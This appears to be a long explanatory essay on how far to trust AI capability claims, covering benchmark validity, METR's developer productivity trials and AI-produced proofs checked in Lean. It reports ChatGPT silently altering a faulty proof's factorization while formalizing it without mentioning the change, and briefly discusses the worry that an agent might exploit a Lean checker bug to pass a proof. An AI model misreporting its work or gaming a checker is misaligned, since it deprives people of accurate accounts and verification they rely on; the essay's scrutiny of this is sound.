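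Some areas have few benchmarks to choose from. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers major model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. When developers tested for social bias at all, a question set called BBQ was either the only bias test or one of two. A claim that a model has little bias may therefore depend on its answers to one set of questions.

A benchmark's popularity with developers is weak evidence that it is valid. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selected benchmarks that several developers had independently included in their release reports, on the assumption that these are "load-bearing evidence of capability." That is a sensible way to decide which benchmarks to audit first, but SWE-bench Verified would have met the same criterion while dozens of its tasks were broken.

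### The case for trusting the scores

Despite these faults, different benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order. Zhu studied 96 model configurations (each a model run at a particular setting) that an independent evaluator had scored on the same 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. A model that beats another on one benchmark will also beat it on a second roughly four times out of five. The correlations would be much weaker if scores mostly reflected the quirks of each test.

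Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Four of the 12 were designed to resemble paid professional work, including one in which models produce the kinds of documents office workers do. Several underlying factors predicted the scores on these four slightly better than a single measure of general ability did. So the pattern of a model's scores contains some useful detail, though a general measure captures most of what the tests have in common.

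Benchmark scores agree partly because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Almost any two tests whose scores rise over time will therefore be correlated. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale. Its measure of capability had a correlation of 0.93 with an index from the research group Epoch AI across 504 models, but the paper cautions that almost any competent measure would correlate as strongly.

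Kearns argues more generally that many flawed tests can combine into a good one, because their separate errors tend to cancel out. This works for errors that differ from test to test, such as wrong answer keys, but not for errors that push all the scores the same way. Such errors could arise if developers train their models on material resembling every popular benchmark. All the predictions in Zhu's study were about other benchmarks, so they can't rule this out.

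The agreement is good evidence for claims about ranking, such as "this model is generally more capable than last year's," but much weaker evidence for claims about how capable a model is in absolute terms. A benchmark full of broken tasks can still rank models correctly, but a 97% score on it doesn't show that a model can fix 97% of software problems. Combined scores can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167.

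### Real work and easy questions

Some evaluators have responded by making tests more like actual use. Epoch AI took 11 tasks from its staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. This benchmark needs human graders, whereas most use only tasks that a computer can grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met about 65% of the requirements on average.

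Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, models tended to settle for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would.

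The 17-point gap is the most useful result here because it shows that two models with nearly the same index score performed quite differently on practical work. The tasks are few and come from a single organization, so another employer might find a smaller gap or the opposite order. The finding that no model met the standard is also easy to overstate. A draft that meets 82% of the requirements would fail as finished work but could still save someone a good deal of time.

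*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, tested 18 models on questions that almost anyone can answer. The 544 questions come in groups of four, each containing an original question and three close variations. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

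On Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and all four versions of a question. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best result, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. The study is more credible because Google's own test ranked a competitor's model first.

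Much of that drop follows from arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each question right, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four versions right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower figure shows that the mistakes are scattered, not that the models have a separate weakness the ordinary score missed. If the models always failed a few questions and always got the others right, the stricter score would have stayed near 97%. Scattered mistakes are harder for users to deal with because there is no particular kind of question to avoid.

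The failures still followed some pattern. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Models also fail more often on this test than on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that some model had already got wrong.

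## Whether AI tools make programmers faster

A model can do well on a coding benchmark without saving programmers any time, because they still have to explain what they want and check what they get. Many claims about time saved rest on programmers' own estimates. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested such estimates in a randomized trial. Experienced developers took longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then and probably speed up such developers now. It is hard to say by how much, partly because many developers no longer want to work without AI.

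### METR's trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. If so, they could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They typically recorded their screens, and they reported how long they had worked, including time spent on changes reviewers requested. They completed 136 tasks with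 AI allowed and 110 without, and the average task took two hours. The researchers also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on time | How long a 60-minute task would take with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
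| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Measured effect | 19% more | 71 minutes |

A survey couldn't have found the slowdown that METR measured in its trial, because people rarely do the same task twice, so developers asked how much time AI saved them have to compare the time they spent with a time they can only imagine. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is also unreliable, since keen users may have been more productive to begin with. METR randomly chose which of each developer's tasks allowed AI, so every developer worked both with and without it. The AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and adjusting for this reduced the slowdown from 34% to 19%. Developers also had to define each task before it was randomly assigned, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one piece of work into several.

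The trial casts doubt on self-reports, yet it relied on developers to report their own working time. Recordings support those reported times. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on reported times and 25% based on the length of the recordings. Developers were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their mistake was in estimating how long they would have worked without AI.

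The recordings and interviews suggest where the time went. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They could have stopped using AI at any time and presumably continued because they thought it was helping. Some also said the work felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

### How far the result applies

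The trial had only 16 developers, so its estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time. It is therefore weak evidence that the slowdown was as large as 19%, but good evidence that these developers were wrong to think AI had saved them 20% of their time.

Another objection is that AI has little to offer people who know their code so well. Becker and colleagues list this familiarity among the likely causes of the slowdown. Developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best, and several found AI useful for unfamiliar ones. The researchers say their results are consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code.

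Developers might also have needed more practice, since only 44% had used Cursor before. METR gave them basic training, and those with earlier experience slowed down about as much as the others. There was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours worked roughly 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. Adding that person's tasks brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero, but two people are too few to show whether long practice helps.

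The technology newsletter Platformer objected that studies like this one lag far behind AI development. The developers mostly used leading models of the time, and according to the paper, later models might well speed up the same people. Citing the slowdown as a fact about current tools would therefore be underclaiming of the kind Bowman described.

### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval, 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but the researchers think the true speedup is probably larger than these estimates.

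The trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though a pay cut to $50 an hour probably contributed. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

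Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each. This reduces the total from 20 hours to 15.5, a saving of 22.5%. If the developer submits only the seven tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no saving, however carefully the researchers assign tasks to be done with or without AI.

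Developers also struggled to say how long each task had taken when they used agents, which can work on a task by themselves for some time, because they often did something else while an agent worked. METR (2026) concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

METR avoided the problem by giving everyone AI in a pilot published on November 30, 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is the gain from using a better model on one task. For the gain from using AI rather than working without it, METR's latest trial estimates are still the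 savings of 18% and 4%, and both are probably too low.

A better model may also make less difference in everyday work. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarizes a study by Yining Hua of Harvard. A US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks in June 2026, and most of the affected developers went back to Opus 4.8. Their rate of getting code accepted into projects barely changed. The study is observational and the period was short, so it can't rule out a benefit that takes longer to appear.

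### What people say about their own speed

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and they produce larger estimates of the gains from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and managers, in early 2026. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Both can be true if people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even if it added little to the project.

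Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR (2026) also criticized Anthropic for citing a staff survey in a risk report, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

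Records of people's work avoid some of the problems with memory. METR (2026) used transcripts of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions to estimate how much time the tool had saved them. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13, but they covered only tasks for which the staff had chosen to use Claude Code. The researcher who analyzed the transcripts considered these estimates a rough upper limit and thought the true productivity gain was much smaller.

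### From written code to used software

Two larger studies from 2026 counted what developers produced instead of timing them. One, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review). The monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests per developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

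AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18% since developers started using AI, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods may understate a benefit that grows over months. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the study is better evidence that output rose than of the exact amount.

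The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. But the load on each reviewer doubled, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. The study could have missed problems that take longer to appear.

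Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down on large, mature projects.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

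| What the researchers counted | Level with AI tools, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions of software) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The result from He et al. doesn't conflict with this, because a pull request comes between a commit and a release. Someone still has to review the change, combine it with others and decide what to release. If AI speeds up the coding while people do the rest at their old pace, unfinished work piles up at the later steps.

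Demirer and colleagues put a number on this bottleneck. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code and the human work that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what this implies, suppose both matter equally and each starts at 1:

Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity of 0.25, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If human work stays at 1, tripling the code raises output by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

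The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The marketplaces also don't include software that companies write for their own use.

### Company figures on AI-written code

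Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the month before. This figure doesn't measure how much more work gets done. If a programmer used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 10 while Claude writes 90, Claude's share is 90% but the amount of code is the same. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests also carried an AI label by April 2026, when output per developer had roughly doubled.

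Anthropic has also said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This measures volume, and Demirer and colleagues' table shows how little of an increase in code may reach users. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argues from the figure that researchers at Anthropic at least doubled their effective output. Kwa's calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer code for the same job. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

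METR later looked for more direct evidence in an 11-week assessment inside Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

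## Claims that AI solved open mathematical problems

Anyone with the right training can check a mathematical proof without trusting whoever produced it, unlike the evidence METR saw inside Anthropic, which outsiders can't check. Mathematicians got much better at checking AI results in about a year. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, then deleted the post after it emerged that people had already solved them. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was too long for anyone to read, but other mathematicians confirmed within about a day that it was correct.

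An announcement that AI has solved a problem can be wrong because the proof contains a mistake or solves a different problem from the one announced. Even if the proof is correct and solves the announced problem, the announcement may credit the AI with other people's ideas. Evidence on one of these points is little help in judging the others.

### Ten problems that people had already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing on a website in 2023 (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*). In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems" (Olson, 2025, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*). Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the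 solutions.

On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. He started the list partly because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved," and some of those solutions were years old.

Weil claimed in his post that the model had invented proofs, but it had found existing ones. Finding a forgotten solution in an old paper is useful work, though it takes a different ability from inventing a proof. Olson undersold that work by writing that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own.

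People trying to be careful made the same mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder. By January 4, the pair had a solution to Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

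Two Google DeepMind teams also reported how many problems they had tried, which most announcements leave out. The first ran Gemini on 700 conjectures that the site listed as open. It solved four and found old solutions to nine more, so people had already solved more than two thirds of the problems it resolved. The second team reported in May 2026 that its agent had solved 9 of 353 problems, or about 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Nine solutions are impressive at that price, but a reader who saw only the nine would badly overestimate the agent's chance of solving the next one.

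### Two counterexamples

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a much better-known Erdős conjecture, from 1946. It concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with one-unit spacing, most points have one neighbor to the right and one above, so there are almost 2*n* such pairs. A grid of a million points has 1,998,000. Erdős knew that other arrangements give slightly more pairs, but he conjectured that none gives many more. For any fixed ε above zero, he expected the count to stay below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

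The conjecture is about what happens as *n* grows, so no single drawing can refute it. The model had to describe arrangements for larger and larger *n* and prove that they exceed the limit for some fixed ε. Its argument used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics, so checking it required experts.

OpenAI published the proof with a companion paper in which nine outside mathematicians, including some critics of earlier claims, explained why it was correct and gave a simpler version. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he "would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

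A company chooses which experts' comments to publish with its own result, and another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, announced in July that he was joining OpenAI. Mathematicians' later work provided better evidence. Within weeks they had substantially improved the result, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

The mathematician Melanie Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that very similar ideas had already appeared in the literature and that the model hadn't credited them. She said it would be professional malpractice for a person to knowingly omit that credit.

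A reader who knows some calculus could check the next major result without help. In July 2026 Alpöge announced on X that he had used Anthropic's Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about functions that move points using only polynomials, such as *x* + *y*². The Jacobian determinant, calculated from the function's derivatives, measures how much the function stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can send every point back to where it started.

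Two simple functions of two variables show what a counterexample needs:

- The function (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*) has determinant 1 × 1 − 2*y* × 0 = 1, which is constant. It can be reversed, by (*u*, *v*) → (*u* − *v*², *v*).
- The function (*x*, *y*) → (*x*², *y*) sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0). It can't be reversed, because nothing in the output shows which point you started from. But its determinant is 2*x*, which isn't constant.

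A counterexample has to combine the constant determinant of the first function with the merged points of the second. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* explains that Alpöge's function has three variables and a determinant of −2. You can check it in three steps:

1. Differentiate each of the three output formulas with respect to *x*, *y* and *z*, which gives nine derivatives.
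2. Arrange them in a three-by-three grid and multiply out the determinant. Every term containing a variable should cancel, leaving −2.
3. Put in the points that are supposed to merge and confirm that they give the same output.

The conjecture also fails in four or more dimensions, because adding coordinates that the function leaves unchanged keeps the determinant at −2, and the same points still map to the same output. The original two-dimensional version remains open.

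Well-known mathematicians had published proofs of the Jacobian conjecture that turned out to contain subtle errors. Proofs are prone to such errors because they have to cover every case, while Alpöge's counterexample needs only one case to work. It disproves the conjecture regardless of how he found it. When he announced it, he had not explained how he prompted the model, so people could be certain of the result without knowing how much of the work was his.

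### How Lean checks a proof

Few results fit in a social media post. To check longer ones, mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a proof assistant in which proofs are written in a formal language. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. Someone who hasn't finished the proof can write "sorry" in its place, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* shows with the theorem that 2 equals 2.

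Lean's kernel doesn't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers," but Lean's natural numbers include zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of this version, so the slip would be noticed. A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

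### The ten results of August 2026

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten more results from an unreleased model called Astra. One disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from a group, but this usually loses information, so different groups can have the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that different groups in a particularly rigid class always have different algebras. Weisstein reports in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* that OpenAI constructed infinitely many different groups in that class with the same algebra.

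Nielsen objected that the Lean code for this result did not match the conjecture. Someone who knows the field has to check this by comparing the code's definitions of the groups and their algebras with the usual ones, because running Lean again would not reveal a mismatch. Even if the code did prove something else, the written proof could still be correct, and specialists can check it separately. Weisstein lists the conjecture as disproved.

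Other complaints were about credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that one proof, about packing balls in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions, depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator. OpenAI's paper presented the argument as new, and Miller accused the company of misconduct. Another result answered an old question about whether simpler groups can approximate every group. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

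OpenAI's press release originally said that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade." Those papers show that this was wrong, and OpenAI changed the wording. Fournier-Facio thought the company's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper itself and blamed its "big PR machine" for the exaggeration. None of this casts doubt on the proofs. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result on groups "creative and at the same time elementary."

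### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up," meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. The problem allows an outside force to push the fluid, as long as the force is smooth too.

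Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the solution to work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They built flows from infinitely many layers, with the coarser layers greatly amplifying the finer ones (Tao, 2026). This produced a blowup for related equations, but the force it required wasn't smooth enough for the prize problem.

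On September 7, 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Alpöge had overcome this obstacle for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They had used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. Twelve hours later, OpenAI announced a proof of blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, and another model had written it in Lean in another 17 hours. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, put the computing cost at several million dollars.

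Lean confirmed that the theorem was correct, and the dispute that followed was about credit. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI acknowledged that rumors of their success had prompted its attempt. Bubeck denied that the company had used the pair's prompts or proofs, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. TNW cautioned that some of Buckmaster's allegations concerned private conversations, of which there was no independent account. OpenAI credited the pair with reaching the Euler result first and claimed the Navier–Stokes result for itself.

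The Lean code doesn't record where the ideas came from, so it can't settle this dispute. OpenAI's internal logs might help, but outsiders can't see them. Researchers who use a company's models for unpublished work therefore have to trust its word that nobody there will exploit that work. The contribution of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa is much clearer. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called them the heroes of the story.

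Despite the quarrel, Buckmaster wrote that "the sheer magnitude of what frontier models can now do" was a far bigger story than the one in his statement, according to Scientific American. In November he and Alpöge, again with a lot of help from AI, proved a blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no external force.

### Written proofs that differ from their Lean versions

OpenAI described its Lean code as a formalization of the results in its written Navier–Stokes paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed that the two proofs differ, and that a correct Lean proof is not evidence of whether the written one is correct.

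Their simplest example concerns the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factored it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². That factorization is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the proof. Someone who saw only that the code had passed might think the original argument was correct.

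The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof are less dramatic. One lemma, or intermediate result, limits the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives. The written version uses *m* + 4 derivatives of another function to do this, while the Lean version uses *m* + 5, so its lemma is weaker. The kernel accepted the final theorem, so the weaker lemma is evidently enough for the Lean proof. In another place, both the estimate and the argument for it differ. When asked to look for discrepancies, GPT-6 Astra found the first one in under four minutes.

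Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct and don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Their warning matters because mathematicians read and reuse the written version, including its lemmas. They also argue that translating mathematics faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible text, so a specialist can still compare one lemma with one piece of code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

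The gap was sometimes much larger. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. In his Xena post, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for around 38 of them, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more, so a reader who assumed it did would be responsible for the mistake. Still, papers with code seemed more reliable. Three papers had to be withdrawn because of a sign error, and none of them included Lean code.

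### Buzzard's four questions and the Riemann hypothesis

Buzzard published his post on November 12, 2026, to explain what people should ask before they trust AI-generated Lean code. Eight days later Alpöge released the Riemann proof.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Near a large number *n*, roughly one number in ln *n* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these odds for every number to 10 billion predicts about 455,055,600 primes, which is about 3,100 more than the true count of 455,052,511. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that, if the hypothesis is true, this error never grows much faster than the square root of *n*, which here is 100,000. Checking more primes can't prove this, because there are infinitely many.

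Alpöge's proof covers the Riemann Hypothesis and a generalization of it. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no written proof, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof of the original hypothesis and answered each of Buzzard's questions.

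| Buzzard's question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement say what mathematicians mean? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had checked it |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does it prove that statement? | Yes. Two independent programs confirmed the match |
| Does it rely on a bug in Lean? | No. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof |

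Finding out what a Lean proof proves is unusually easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already includes the definitions needed to state it briefly. For the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, a draft statement needs more than 10,000 additional lines of code. Experts would have to read those lines before they could tell what a Lean proof of the conjecture had proved.

Compiling means running the code through Lean from start to finish, which takes a powerful computer when there are millions of lines. Anthropic had earlier asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, so it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

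The third question matters because a changed definition somewhere in a huge body of code can make a line that looks like the Riemann hypothesis mean something easier to prove. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. A program called comparator then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement.

The danger behind the fourth question was real. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus proof a few lines long. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has seen no agent do this without being told to. He had nevertheless just built con-leche, a checker proven never to accept a false statement,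 assuming standard set theory is sound. The Riemann proof passed con-leche, Lean's own kernel and several other checkers written in different programming languages.

These checks avoid the experimenters' regress seen in the dispute between Google and its critics over AlphaChip, where people judged whether a test was competent partly by whether AlphaChip won. People can judge whether a proof checker works without knowing whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, because they can test the checker on other proofs or prove that it is reliable. Skeptics can also repeat the checks with few resources. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own and published the scripts. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that a second kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

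Angela Collier, an astrophysicist who makes popular science videos, was not persuaded. She joked online about solving the hypothesis with an AI and told readers, "It's 250,000 pages so you cannot check it." sunshowers (2026) replied in *When science communicators spread misinformation* that Lean was designed to solve this problem. If Lean's logic is sound and the program applies it correctly, people can know that a proof is valid without understanding it.

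Aaronson noted on the day of the release that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been withdrawn.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a proof by a person that appeared on the same day. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on it. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems to Vakil. The draft was far easier to read than Alpöge's proof, but much harder to verify.

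### A correct proof that nobody yet understands

The Lean check showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true but not why. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three of Alpöge's results by how well people have "digested" them. The Euler proof is readable. The Navier–Stokes proof has a clear strategy but needs a proper write-up. The Riemann proof ranks last because it existed only as code.

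People began trying to understand the proof almost at once. Rubinstein used several AI models to draft a 265-page guide, but the draft relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't fully prove. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a Lean proof of the same theorems that passed the same kinds of checks. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to explain the ideas in their own terms.

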